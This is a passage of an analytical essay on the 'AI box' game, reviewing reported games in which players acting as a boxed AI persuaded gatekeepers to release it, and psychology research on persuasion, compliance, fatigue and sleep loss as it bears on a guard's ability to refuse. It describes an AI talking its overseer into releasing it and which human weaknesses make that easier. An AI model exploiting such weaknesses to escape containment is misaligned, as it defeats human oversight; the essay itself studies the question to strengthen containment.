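Friendship between the players could help either side. Tuxedage advises people never to play against friends, because a friend playing the AI knows what will work on the gatekeeper, and the gatekeeper will feel more sympathy. Tarwedge and Datawitch both released someone they knew well. But after losing to Alexei, whom he had met, Tuxedage thought that knowing each other might have handicapped them both. He had misjudged Alexei's personality, and Alexei was familiar with his methods.

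Money seems to matter more. In games played for nothing or for up to $40, gatekeepers released the AI five times and refused once. In the five games known to have been played for hundreds or thousands of dollars, they released it once and refused four times. The gatekeeper who released it in that group later wrote that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see the methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could beat anyone with a real outside motive to win, whether money or status.

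This pattern supports the complaint that gatekeepers give in because refusing isn't worth much to them, but it comes from only a few games. The stakes in Tuxedage's last two wins are missing, and he had said that future games would cost $3,000, plus another $3,000 if he won. If those gatekeepers paid close to that, the pattern mostly disappears.

It also matters who gets the money. SoundLogic's payment went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute, and Alexei's would have gone there too. Tuxedage said that donating the proceeds of the SoundLogic game ruled out a secret refund. But a gatekeeper who thinks well of MIRI loses less by paying it than by paying a stranger. A commenter on the 2024 game had the better idea of making the gatekeeper pay a charity he would prefer not to support, and raising the sum until losing it would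 hurt.

### The suspicion of staged releases

Some readers suspect that gatekeepers let the AI out to publicise the dangers of AI, or only agreed to say that they had. The players deny it. One of Yudkowsky's gatekeepers wrote that they had used no cheap tricks and had followed both the letter and the spirit of the protocol. Datawitch promised that Ra really had been convincing, and said the post was meant as a write-up that others might find useful, not as a case against boxing. Tuxedage pointed out that SoundLogic was a stranger to him, wanted to win, and had won all his previous games as gatekeeper. These denials are weak evidence, because people who had staged a release would deny it too.

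The circumstances of the 2015 game are better evidence than any denial that it wasn't staged for publicity. pinkgothic did not belong to the LessWrong community, and Tarwedge gave human-level general AI only a 30% chance of arriving this century, an odd view for someone staging a publicity stunt. In the log, the players promised not to publish it, though they later agreed to do so. Players seeking publicity would be unlikely to promise secrecy first, although they could have planned that too.

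The suspicion is harder to dismiss for the earlier games, but it doesn't require anyone to have lied. A gatekeeper might sincerely try to win for two hours, get tired, and then find it easier to give in because losing would at least help a cause he cares about, a reason a real guard would not have. He could still truthfully say that the AI player had persuaded him.

### What secrecy hides

Only one release in the table has a public log, and it drew the reaction that Yudkowsky had kept his own logs secret to avoid. The first commenter on pinkgothic's post said that if he were worried about an unfriendly AI, he would never do what the gatekeeper had done, though he added that somebody would. Another reader still didn't believe the result and said he was confused, but he accepted that this game seemed real, which he would not grant for the private ones. A third now thought it very likely that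 a sane person of average intelligence would let an AI out.

Publication therefore convinced at least one sceptic that a game had taken place, but it didn't establish whether the same thing would work on anyone else. Pinkgothic had assumed that Yudkowsky would object to publication, but he did not. The private games have had only partial checks. Leotal read the log of the SoundLogic game, and Alexei read the log of the anonymous one. Each confirmed that the players had kept to the rules, but both were former opponents of Tuxedage, and a log can't fully show how hard a gatekeeper was trying.

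Privacy changes how people play, which is a better reason for it than keeping doubters humble. Datawitch had written things to Ra that were too personal to post, and believed the conversation would have gone differently without the expectation of privacy. A commenter added that gatekeepers who know the log will appear online have a huge incentive not to become known as the person who gave in. Publishing the logs would therefore provide better evidence but make release less likely. That might make the game a better test of whether a real guard could resist, since a real guard also has a reputation to lose. One reader offered to play gatekeeper with the logs released, and reported that every prospective AI player had backed out.

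### Why the score gives no rate

Some gatekeeper wins go unreported, since a gatekeeper who says no for two hours has little to write about. One commenter on the 2024 game said they had won "predictably" as gatekeeper without reporting it, and asked whether others had done the same. Another said they had easily beaten a friend in about 2015. A commenter under *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating* claimed to be undefeated as gatekeeper. The table omits these games and SoundLogic's earlier wins because nobody gave enough detail to count them.

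The true release rate could be much lower than the reported one because some refusals go unreported. Suppose that only 1 game in 20 ends in release. Public reports would still be evenly split between releases and refusals if players were 19 times as likely to report a release as a refusal. If 1 game in 5 ends in release, they would need to be only four times as likely. Nobody knows the real reporting ratio, so an even split is consistent with a wide range of true rates.

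Yudkowsky and Tuxedage won six of their eleven games. Both reported their defeats, so unreported refusals are less of a problem here. But they chose their opponents, and Yudkowsky stopped after two straight losses. Ten more games could have raised or lowered his win rate. These results show how two practised persuaders did against particular volunteers, under rules that changed from game to game. Tuxedage, for instance, forbade gatekeepers to reply "k" to everything or to browse other websites, both of which he thought Yudkowsky's rules allowed.

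A win for the gatekeeper doesn't always mean that the AI was contained. In *I played as AI in AI box and it was generally frustrating*, the gatekeeper won by behaving like a bureaucracy. He kept checking with somebody or announcing that a test was illegal. Yet by the end he had given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and to live video from people's phones, and it had released nanobots into the atmosphere. The AI player conceded that in real life this would be much like letting the AI out, but under the rules it counted as a refusal.

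At most, the games show that a human can sometimes persuade another human to release the AI. One genuine case is enough to show that, and the 2015 game is the best candidate because outsiders can read most of what happened. It doesn't disprove other people's claims that they would never release the AI, but Tarwedge and Datawitch had been just as sure about themselves.

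## Experiments on ordinary, unpressured people

Persuasion experiments largely avoid the selection problems of the AI box games because researchers assign people to persuaders at random and count the failures too. The participants are ordinary volunteers, most of them presumably rested and sober, and nobody threatens them. But researchers usually ask them to do much less than release an AI, often just to rate their opinion again on a scale.

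### How far skilled persuaders move opinions

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders, including champion debaters. They ran four preregistered experiments, publishing their plans before collecting data, and analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people.

The first three experiments measured changes in opinion. Each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI. Conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, and the shifts reported below are relative to that group.

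| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Average shift (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Laypeople selected by a tournament | 87 | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
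| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The opponents were skilled. The selected laypeople came from roughly the top tenth of 1,154 tournament entrants, and the canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. Every debater had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, and the best performers in most groups could win up to £1,000.

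Skill and preparation helped. The coached debaters moved opinions about twice as far as random laypeople did, but still by less than 10 points out of 100. The highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, though the statistical model pulls individual scores towards the group average and could hide a rare talent. Without that adjustment, 3 of 318 estimates were nominally above the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance. The practised players who won several box games as the AI may have had an unusual gift, but this experiment found no sign of one among people selected for persuasive ability.

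The AI systems shifted opinions by about 13.9 points in the first two experiments. Much of their lead seems to come from how much they can write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

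An AI that beats coached champions is above human level in this medium, though it is hardly a transhuman mind. The results for human persuaders and for the slowed AI are therefore more relevant to the claim about human-level minds. They also suggest that a gatekeeper could remove some of an AI's advantage by slowing the text terminal, at least against systems like these.

The slowed AI made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation, compared with about 37 at full speed. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted the size of the shift well, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated with whether participants thought their partner had lied (r = 0.05). This supports the gatekeeper who refuses to treat a convincing case as evidence of safety, because people in his position can't easily tell when someone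 is misleading them.

AI had a smaller advantage in earlier experiments. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled studies comparing language models with humans and found no significant overall difference in persuasiveness, with an estimate of about 0.02 standard deviations in favour of the models. There were few studies, and most of the variation between their results was associated with the model, conversation design and subject. These findings are compatible with those of Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested newer models in conversations that let the AI use its speed.

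Most of the persuasion wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the opinion experiments. Among the 2,782 who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Fading would matter a great deal in a political campaign, but it helps little when the decision is irreversible. SoundLogic had second thoughts after releasing Tuxedage's AI, but with a real AI they would have come too late.

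### Giving away real money

The fourth experiment measured an action instead of an opinion. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI or a canvasser. The 18 canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the same charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

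The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers, but much of its lead came from larger donations rather than more donors. The share of participants who donated anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI. Releasing an AI is a yes-or-no decision, so the 6-point difference is the better guide to what a gatekeeper would do.

Donating also differs from releasing an AI in what people stand to lose and why they would do it. The participants had just received the pound, the cause was good, and nobody had resolved beforehand to keep the money. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the stakes were low, and that people who volunteer for paid online surveys may respond differently from people who would avoid such conversations. The experiment shows that text can change what people do as well as what they tell a researcher, but not that it can make them do something they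 expect to be disastrous.

### Quiz takers with a reason to resist

Participants in an opinion study lose nothing by changing their minds. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments that gave people a financial reason to resist bad advice. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question, and could earn more by answering correctly. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. For each question, the computer randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker followed their advice. The researchers told quiz takers that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

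People taking a quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell by about 8 points, to 62.4%, when a human argued for the wrong answer, and by about 15 points, to 55.1%, when Claude did. Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 35% of the time when a human recommended it, but that figure exaggerates the persuader's influence, because people working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong.

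Quiz takers varied widely in how often they followed a human persuader. Across all ten questions, at least one never did, even when the persuader was right, and at least one always did. Some of this variation is luck. If everyone had the same 35% chance of being misled on each of five questions, individual scores would still have a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. The actual standard deviation among people facing human persuaders was about 28 points, so they probably did differ in how easily they were misled, but by less than the raw scores suggest.

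Quiz takers also grew more resistant to the AI. Their compliance with Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, while their compliance with its correct answers fell only slightly. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for a wrong one, their overall compliance with Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. This looks like a quick version of Scott Alexander's lesson about clever cranks. But Liu and colleagues found no similar decline with human persuaders, so we can't safely assume that a gatekeeper becomes harder for a human to persuade as the session goes on.

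A quiz taker should also be easier to mislead than a gatekeeper. The persuader was right about half the time, so anyone who ignored all advice gave up useful help, whereas a gatekeeper can ignore everything the AI says without losing anything the game rewards. Quiz takers were warned only that the advice might be unhelpful, while a gatekeeper is told that the AI's one goal is to be released and that he must not release it.

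### Why the average doesn't settle it

A persuader who shifts average opinion by 10 points may get no releases or many, depending on how the shift is spread across gatekeepers. Suppose researchers could score each gatekeeper's willingness to release the AI from 0 to 100, and anyone who reaches 70 opens the box. Before the conversation, the scores follow a bell curve with an average of 20 and a standard deviation of 10.

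In one version of the example, the persuader moves everybody by exactly 10 points. The new average is 30, so the threshold is still four standard deviations away, and about 3 gatekeepers in 100,000 reach it. A test of a thousand people would almost certainly produce no releases, even though the average shift would be easy to detect.

Now suppose that the persuader has no effect on four people in five but raises the fifth person's score by 50 points. The average shift is still 10, so someone who knew only the average could not tell this persuader from the previous one. But the people whose scores rose now average 70, so half of them reach the threshold. That means 10 releases per 100 gatekeepers, over 3,000 times as many as before.

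Real people's responses may resemble the second case more closely. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), Moore, Goodman and colleagues had the language model GPT-5 argue with people about statements such as "Social media are making people stupid." Participants rated their belief after every message, so the researchers could see when it changed. GPT-5 argued for the statement if a participant began at or below the midpoint of the scale, and against it otherwise.

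The researchers sorted people into two groups by how their positions changed over time. One group of 44 ended about 4 points closer to the AI's side on a 100-point scale. The other 40 people moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer. The average for all 84 is about 23 points, which describes neither group well. The sorting method produces however many groups a researcher requests, so these may be two halves of one continuous range, but even then, many people moved much further than the average.

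A gatekeeper can open the box at any moment, so the outcome depends on his greatest willingness during the conversation, even if he later drifts back. Experiments that measure opinion only before and after the conversation can miss a brief peak. Someone who wavered badly in the middle and then recovered would look almost unmoved in such a study, but as a gatekeeper he might already have released the AI.

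Most of these statements had no bearing on the participants' own lives. In another part of the study, though, 106 people brought real decisions, such as whether to leave a job for a less stressful one. The AI shifted their beliefs significantly more than an irrelevant conversation did. Believing that one should leave a job is closer to a decision than holding an opinion about social media, but a person who believes it may still not quit.

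Hackenburg and colleagues also counted how many people changed sides. Of those who initially opposed a policy, between 24% and 34% supported it after talking to a human persuader, depending on the type of persuader, and 48% did after talking to an AI. These figures are much more striking than the average shifts, though they come from the same conversations. We can't infer a release rate from them, because someone who starts slightly below the midpoint of the scale can cross it with a small change of opinion, while a gatekeeper who has promised himself to refuse starts much further from it.

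To find out how many gatekeepers would cross a high threshold, an experiment would have to set one and count the people who cross it. The study would need to be large, because even if 300 forewarned gatekeepers all refused, the true release rate could still be as high as about 1%. Someone who knew the general rate would still have to judge whether he was one of the few who give in.

### Handing over an unlocked phone

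People who say they could never be persuaded are predicting their own behavior. Sommers and Bohns (2019), in *The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent*, tested this kind of prediction with a request that most people expected to refuse. The experimenter, a fellow undergraduate in everyday clothes, asked students who had come for a study to unlock their phones and hand them over to be taken out of the room "to check for some things".

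Of the 103 students who received the request, 100 handed over their phones, 56 of them without hesitating. A separate group of 100 students met the same experimenters in a similar room but only had to imagine the request. Of these, 27.6% said they would comply, and 14.1% thought a reasonable person would. Students were assigned to the two groups at random, so the groups should have been similar. If they were, at least about 70 in every 100 students would have predicted that they would refuse, then complied when asked.

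In a second experiment, the researchers told some students that they had the right to refuse and that refusing would not affect their payment. Compliance was 83.0% (44 of 53) with this notice and 90.4% (47 of 52) without it, a difference too small to show whether the notice had any effect. Most students who received the notice understood that they could refuse without penalty, but most complied anyway. This is the weak point in the argument that a gatekeeper can always just say no.

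Participants underestimated other people's compliance even when offered a bonus for accuracy. Sommers and Bohns (2024) asked people online how many of 16,228 drivers had let Los Angeles police search their cars. The average guess was 65%, whereas all but three drivers had agreed. Police authority complicates that comparison, but *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance* also examines whether the underestimate holds for other types of search, other consequences and other groups of people.

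Guarding a dangerous system is quite different from deciding whether to hand over a phone. The students had no warning, no prepared rule and little reason to expect harm, since they were in a university laboratory and would presumably get their phones back, as they did after about five seconds. A gatekeeper knows what the AI wants before it says anything, and his only job is to refuse. Communicating through a terminal probably also makes it easier for him to refuse. Sommers and Bohns suggest that people comply partly because a refusal implies that the person asking can't be trusted, and earlier studies found lower compliance with requests made by email or flyer than with those made face to face.

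They also suggest that students may have handed over their phones without thinking. This could hardly explain a release, which has to be deliberate and usually comes after hours of talk. On the other hand, the experimenter made one short request and gave almost no reason for it, while an AI player can spend those hours learning what the gatekeeper cares about. The 97% compliance rate is therefore almost no guide to how often gatekeepers would open the box.

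The error in prediction is more relevant. Students who faced the request rated their freedom to refuse at 3.3 on a seven-point scale, while those who only imagined it expected 4.1. The second group sat in the same kind of room and looked at the same experimenters, but still failed to foresee how refusing would feel. A first-time gatekeeper who calmly pictures himself typing "no" is in much the same position, but has to imagine a far longer and stranger conversation.

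The experiment is also limited as a test of confident claims, because the researchers asked students whether they would comply, not how sure they were. A student who thought refusal slightly more likely than not gave the same answer as one who was almost certain of refusing. The results show that ordinary forecasts of refusal can be badly wrong, but not how often people are wrong when they feel certain.

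### Feeling harder to persuade than other people

Someone might accept all this about people in general and still believe he is an exception. In 2002, Brad Sagarin and colleagues studied how to train people to recognise and resist unscrupulous persuasion. Coutinho and Sagarin (2007) extended that work to adverts that misuse claims of scarcity in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*. They tried to build resistance by dispelling participants' illusions of invulnerability. The reasoning is that people who think they can't be manipulated are easier to manipulate, presumably because they see little reason to protect themselves.

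The gatekeepers' forecasts before their games partly fit this pattern, since all those who compared themselves with an average person thought they were much harder to persuade. If most people believe this about themselves, the belief is little help in telling who is right.

Overconfidence could also affect how a gatekeeper prepares. One who thinks he might give in has a reason to set an alarm for the end of the session, write down his rule and decide in advance when he will leave. Tarwedge, who was certain of winning, never checked the clock. Losing a game may not make someone safer, though, given Datawitch's pessimism about a rematch.

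## Experiments on tired, distracted and drugged people

Most volunteers in persuasion experiments are presumably rested and sober, so their results can't show whether being rested or sober makes people harder to persuade. People who add these conditions to the claim assume that it does. If they are right, the conditions protect the gatekeeper, and one who gave in at the end of an exhausting day has a partial excuse. Otherwise, he could drop both conditions and lose almost no protection.

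The research is hard to apply because it covers three different outcomes. Persuasion experiments test whether people come to agree with a message. Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one is convinced. *The relationship of compliance with immediate and delayed suggestibility* attributes it mainly to eagerness to please and a wish to avoid conflict. Suggestibility is the readiness to accept what a questioner implies, and psychologists often measure it with the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale. *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate to* describes the scale, on which people score points for accepting false details in leading questions and for changing their answers after the questioner criticises them.

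A gatekeeper may open the box because he is persuaded or because he complies without being persuaded, so studies of both persuasion and compliance are relevant. Suggestibility is less relevant because the scale used to measure it identifies people who are unsure what they remember, and a gatekeeper knows that his job is to keep the AI in.

### Arguing back takes attention

People resist a message partly by counterarguing, which means silently thinking of objections as they listen or read. This takes attention, so distraction should make a message harder to resist. But noticing that an argument is good also takes attention, so distraction should interfere with that too.

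*Distraction Can Enhance or Reduce Yielding to Propaganda* (Petty, Wells and Brock, 1976) tested whether distraction makes people easier or harder to persuade. Students listened to a recorded message while they watched a screen and noted where a mark flashed up. Some heard weak arguments that were easy to refute, and others heard strong ones that were hard to refute. Distraction made students agree more with the weak arguments and less with the strong ones. It seems to have blocked the thoughts the message would otherwise have prompted, whether objections or approval.

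This experiment measured persuasion, and its result doesn't imply that distraction makes release more or less likely in general. A distracted gatekeeper is more likely to be persuaded by a weak case for release, because he may miss its faults, but less likely to be persuaded by a case that would impress him if he concentrated. An impressive case doesn't have to be sound, since people are poor at spotting false claims in a conversation. A skilled AI player will presumably choose arguments that survive some thought, so a fully alert gatekeeper may be easier to persuade than a distracted one.

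In *The effects of inoculation, distraction and sensory deprivation on attitude change*, a 1976 thesis from the University of British Columbia, neither distraction nor sensory deprivation made people easier to persuade about a "cultural truism", a belief so widely shared that people rarely hear anyone attack it. The thesis's explanation was that distraction works by disrupting counterarguments. Someone who has never had to defend a belief presumably has few counterarguments ready, so distracting him changes little.

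If distraction works by disrupting counterarguments, it should hurt a gatekeeper who tries to win the debate more than one who simply refuses. Tarwedge seems to have begun his 2015 game by refusing and then started to debate, which left him relying on counterarguments, the defence a tired or distracted person is most likely to lose.

Distraction may also affect a gatekeeper who keeps to his rule, because some evidence suggests that distracted people base their opinions more on their current mood. An AI player who can't win the argument might still benefit if the gatekeeper feels guilty or sorry for it. Extra time to think seems to reduce the effect of mood, and a text terminal helps because the gatekeeper can usually take a minute before he answers.

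### Whether self-control runs out

Psychologists introduced the influential theory of ego depletion in 1998. It holds that self-control works like a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. If the theory is right, a gatekeeper who has to keep refusing for two hours will find it harder as time passes, and even a rested gatekeeper could start out short of self-control after a demanding day at work.

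Wheeler, Briñol and Hermann (2007), in *Resistance to persuasion as self-regulation*, applied the theory to counterarguing. Participants did a task that either did or did not demand self-control, then read a message supporting a policy they were inclined to oppose. Those who had used self-control resisted the message less, mainly when its arguments were specious. This suggests that depletion would make someone easier to persuade to release the AI. It also resembles half of the distraction result, since depleted people were worse at rejecting bad arguments.

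Its weakness is that the theory behind it has since done badly in large tests. Hagger and Chatzisarantis's own analysis of published experiments had found an average effect of 0.62 standard deviations, as they recalled in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise* (2016). With an effect that size, a randomly chosen depleted person would do worse than a randomly chosen fresh one about 67% of the time. But when another team corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, its estimate was close to zero.

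Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants and found no depletion effect. Dang (2016), in a commentary on that project titled *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, doubted that its task was depleting enough. In the original task, people formed a habit of crossing out every letter "e" and then had to override it by following more complicated rules on text that was hard to read. The replication used complicated rules without first having people form the habit.

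Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to answer this kind of objection. They asked experts on depletion to propose suitable tasks, and the participating laboratories rated the proposals before anyone collected data. Thirty-six laboratories tested 3,531 people. In 20 of them, participants crossed out letters under easy or hard rules, then worked on geometric puzzles that had no solution while researchers timed how long each person kept trying. In the other 16, participants wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions, then answered questions that required careful estimation.

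The planned analysis found an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. With an effect that small, a depleted person would do worse than a fresh one about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The data were four times more likely if there was no effect than if there was an effect of around 0.3. Vohs and colleagues had excluded 30% of participants under rules set in advance, for reasons such as making too many errors or using their phones. When they included everyone, the effect became significant but was still only 0.08.

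The effect was also larger among people who reported more fatigue, which might mean that depletion is real for those whom a task actually tires. However, participants rated their fatigue after both tasks, so someone who gave up early on the puzzles could have blamed tiredness afterward. The analysis was also exploratory, and the result needs a separate test before anyone relies on it.

Researchers still disagree about whether ego depletion exists. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, argued that even the 36-laboratory test didn't settle the question either way. A more recent overview in *Exercising self-control increases responsivity to hedonic and eudaimonic rewards* notes that some other preregistered experiments found significant effects, though smaller than the researchers expected. None of the large replications measured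 persuasion, so they don't directly refute Wheeler and colleagues' result, but they remove much of the reason to expect it to hold up.

A long conversation might still wear someone down, and the most plausible reason is its duration. Crossing out letters takes a few minutes, while an AI box game takes at least two hours. *Prolonged exertion of self-control causes increased sleep-like frontal brain activity* reports that about 45 minutes of tasks requiring self-control changed people's social choices in two separate samples, and suggests that the usual tasks are too short to affect most people. The tired participants were more inclined to fight. That is a different outcome from persuasion or compliance, but an irritable gatekeeper seems more likely to refuse to release the AI.

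### Agreeing without acting

Even if tired people are easier to persuade, they may not act on their new opinions. Itzchakov, Uziel and Wood (2018), in *When attitudes and habits don't correspond*, measured agreement and choice in three experiments with a total of 339 people.

In the first experiment, 98 meat-eating Israeli students copied out a paragraph. Half copied one in English, their second language, and had to type with their weaker hand and leave out every space and every letter "e". The others copied a Hebrew paragraph normally. They all then watched a four-minute video in favour of a vegan diet. The students given the harder task rated veganism at 6.4 on a nine-point scale, compared with 5.5 for the others.

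In what looked like a separate study, the students then read reviews of two vegan restaurants and two that served meat, and chose one for a possible free meal. Of the depleted students, 48% chose a vegan restaurant, compared with 52% of the others, so the extra agreement had no visible effect on their choices. Students who liked veganism more were more likely to choose a vegan restaurant if they were not depleted, but opinion and choice were almost unrelated among the depleted students.

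The third experiment pointed to habit as the reason. Depleted people agreed more with the message but also relied more on their habits. Itzchakov and colleagues mention another possible reason, that opinions people form without much thought tend to be weak and so guide behaviour poorly.

Releasing an AI requires an act, so this research is somewhat reassuring about a gatekeeper who starts to agree with the AI late in the evening. But it is reassuring only if refusing is his habit. A professional guard who has refused a thousand requests has that habit, while a volunteer who adopted his rule that afternoon does not, and may have a stronger habit of helping whoever is talking to him. The experiments also used small samples and a depletion task similar to those that failed in large replications.

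Earlier studies that Itzchakov and colleagues review found that depletion also increased compliance when the persuader made smaller requests before a large one. Every gatekeeper knows that a persuasion attempt is coming, which may cancel out some of this effect. There is evidence that depleted people who are forewarned save their effort for the attempt and then resist as well as people who are not depleted.

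Heemskerk, Smalarz and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms of Self-Regulatory Decline in Accusatorial Interrogations*, tested a situation closer to a gatekeeper's by interviewing students about past misdeeds. In one group, every denial led to 32 tedious follow-up questions, while admissions made students more likely to have to meet a police officer. A second group got the same tedious questions, but their answers didn't affect how many they got. A third group had neither burden.

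In the larger of their two experiments, Heemskerk and colleagues gave some of the 486 students unsolvable word puzzles before the interview to use up their self-control. Those students did not admit to significantly more misdeeds than the others. Taken as a measure of compliance, their admissions favour neither release nor refusal, although the researchers suspect that the puzzles were too mild to use up anyone's self-control.

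Other students did the puzzles after the interview, and the researchers timed how long they kept trying. Across both experiments, those who had faced a choice at every question lasted about 8.5 minutes, those who had sat through the tedious questions without any choice lasted about 10.0, and those who had faced neither the choices nor the tedium lasted about 10.9. In the full sample, only the difference between the first and last groups was significant. Repeatedly having to decide, with each denial prolonging the interview, seems to have tired people more than tedium alone.

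A gatekeeper is in a similar position, because each refusal brings more conversation. But the effect on the students was modest, and it is hard to say that they had become worse at anything, because giving up sooner on an unsolvable puzzle is not obviously a bad decision.

### A night without sleep

The evidence that sleep loss impairs people is much stronger than the evidence that ego depletion does, and one experiment connects sleep loss directly to giving in. In Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues (2016), *Sleep deprivation and false confessions*, students did tasks on a laboratory computer after a warning never to press the Escape key. Some later slept in the laboratory overnight and others stayed awake. In the morning, the researchers asked each of them to sign a false statement that they had pressed the key. The study had 88 participants, according to the Association for Psychological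 Science's *You may confess to a crime you didn't commit*.

On the first request, 18% of the rested students and 50% of the sleep-deprived ones signed. The researchers then made a second request to those who had refused, which raised the totals to 39% and 68%. Science Update's *Sleep Deprivation & False Confessions* (2016) reported that losing a night's sleep nearly tripled the chance of signing on the first request. The odds of doing so were about 4.5 times as high. The sample was small, so the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger.

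The experiment measured compliance, which favours release. Losing a night's sleep raised the share of people who signed at the first request by 32 percentage points, but asking rested people a second time also raised their share by 21 points. A rested gatekeeper is better able to resist, but he will face many more than two requests.

The figures don't carry over to an AI box, because a student can't be certain that he never touched a key and signing seemed to have few consequences, while a gatekeeper knows exactly what releasing the AI means. Berkowitz, Frenda and colleagues also report in *Feeling sleepy?* that sleepless students were especially likely to sign if they had an impulsive style of thinking, which the researchers assessed with puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. So the average probably includes some people who become much more compliant after a sleepless night and others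 who hardly change.

Other experiments found that tired people are more suggestible. *Effects of Length of Sleep Deprivation on Interrogative Suggestibility* (Blagrove, 1996) found that people who had gone without sleep scored higher on the Gudjonsson scale than rested people. In *Sleep deprivation increases formation of false memory* (2016), Lo, Chong and colleagues gave people misleading information about events they had seen earlier. Young adults who had missed a night's sleep were more likely to include it when they recalled the events. So were adults and teenagers who had spent only five hours in bed each night for a week. Many people who would call themselves rested lose nearly that much sleep.

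These results are only weak evidence that an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, because they concern what people remember, and a gatekeeper rarely needs to remember anything complicated. Suggestibility could matter if the AI told him he had agreed to something an hour earlier, but he can scroll up and check.

Lack of sleep may instead make people less trusting. Anderson and Dickinson (2010), in *Bargaining and trust*, had people play games for money after 36 hours without sleep and again when rested. In the trust game, a player can hand money to a stranger, who receives a larger sum and may return some of it. Players handed over less when they had not slept. They were also more willing to reject an unfair offer in another game, even though rejecting it left them with nothing. The experiment did not measure persuasion or compliance, but it suggests that a tired person may be more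 likely to refuse to release an AI, since an AI that promises to behave well after its release is asking for trust.

Tired people may therefore be less trusting and more compliant at the same time. Krizan and Curran (2024), in *How sleep and fatigue shape statements in evidence*, offer an explanation consistent with both. People who have lost sleep avoid effort and want to rest, so a tired suspect may admit to something just to end the questioning, even if he doesn't believe or trust the person asking.

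If that is right, the effect of tiredness on a gatekeeper depends on how he can end the conversation. During the game's compulsory two hours, he can end it by releasing the AI but not by refusing. After that, he can end it just as easily by leaving. Tiredness should therefore increase the chance of release most during those two hours. Yet Datawitch had been free to leave for about two hours before giving in, so a wish to end the conversation doesn't explain that release well.

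Krizan and Curran also report that people without sleep reason less deliberately and rely more on simple rules of thumb. This is a handicap for most decisions, but it might help a gatekeeper whose rule of thumb is to refuse, provided that he doesn't replace that rule with another, such as going along with whoever seems reasonable.

The amount of fatigue also matters, but there is little evidence about it. Most of these experiments kept people awake for at least a night. Krizan and Curran conclude that researchers have not yet established how tired people must be before they falsely admit wrongdoing under pressure. They note that people cope fairly well with mild fatigue if they can choose how to handle a task, and do worse when they have little control over it. Someone who plays after an ordinary working day is much more like the rested volunteers than the sleepless ones, but a rule that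 he must keep engaging with the AI takes away some of the control that would help him cope.

### Misjudging one's own impairment

A gatekeeper who promises to stop when he gets too tired needs to notice when that happens. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness*, Van Dongen and colleagues (2003) studied what people notice as they lose sleep. They gave healthy adults four, six or eight hours in bed each night for two weeks, and kept another group awake for three days. The groups on four or six hours got steadily worse at tests of attention and memory. By the end, they did about as badly as people who had missed one or two whole nights of sleep.

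Participants' ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first and then changed little, while their performance kept declining. After two weeks, people who slept six hours a night felt only slightly sleepy. They had apparently got used to the feeling and didn't notice how much worse they were performing. The tests measured alertness and thinking, so they don't show that these people would have been easier to persuade.

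Krizan and Curran's review also finds that how sleepy people feel is an imperfect guide to how well they perform. It reports that people who gamble while short of sleep become less sensitive to risk and lose more money, but do not become less confident as they tire. A gatekeeper who decides after three hours that he is still thinking clearly and can safely continue is making a similar bet.

Self-reports still have some value. Students in the false-confession experiment who rated themselves as especially sleepy were more likely to sign, whether or not they had slept the night before. A person who feels sleepy therefore has reason to stop, but feeling alert is weaker evidence that it is safe to continue, particularly after weeks of bad sleep.

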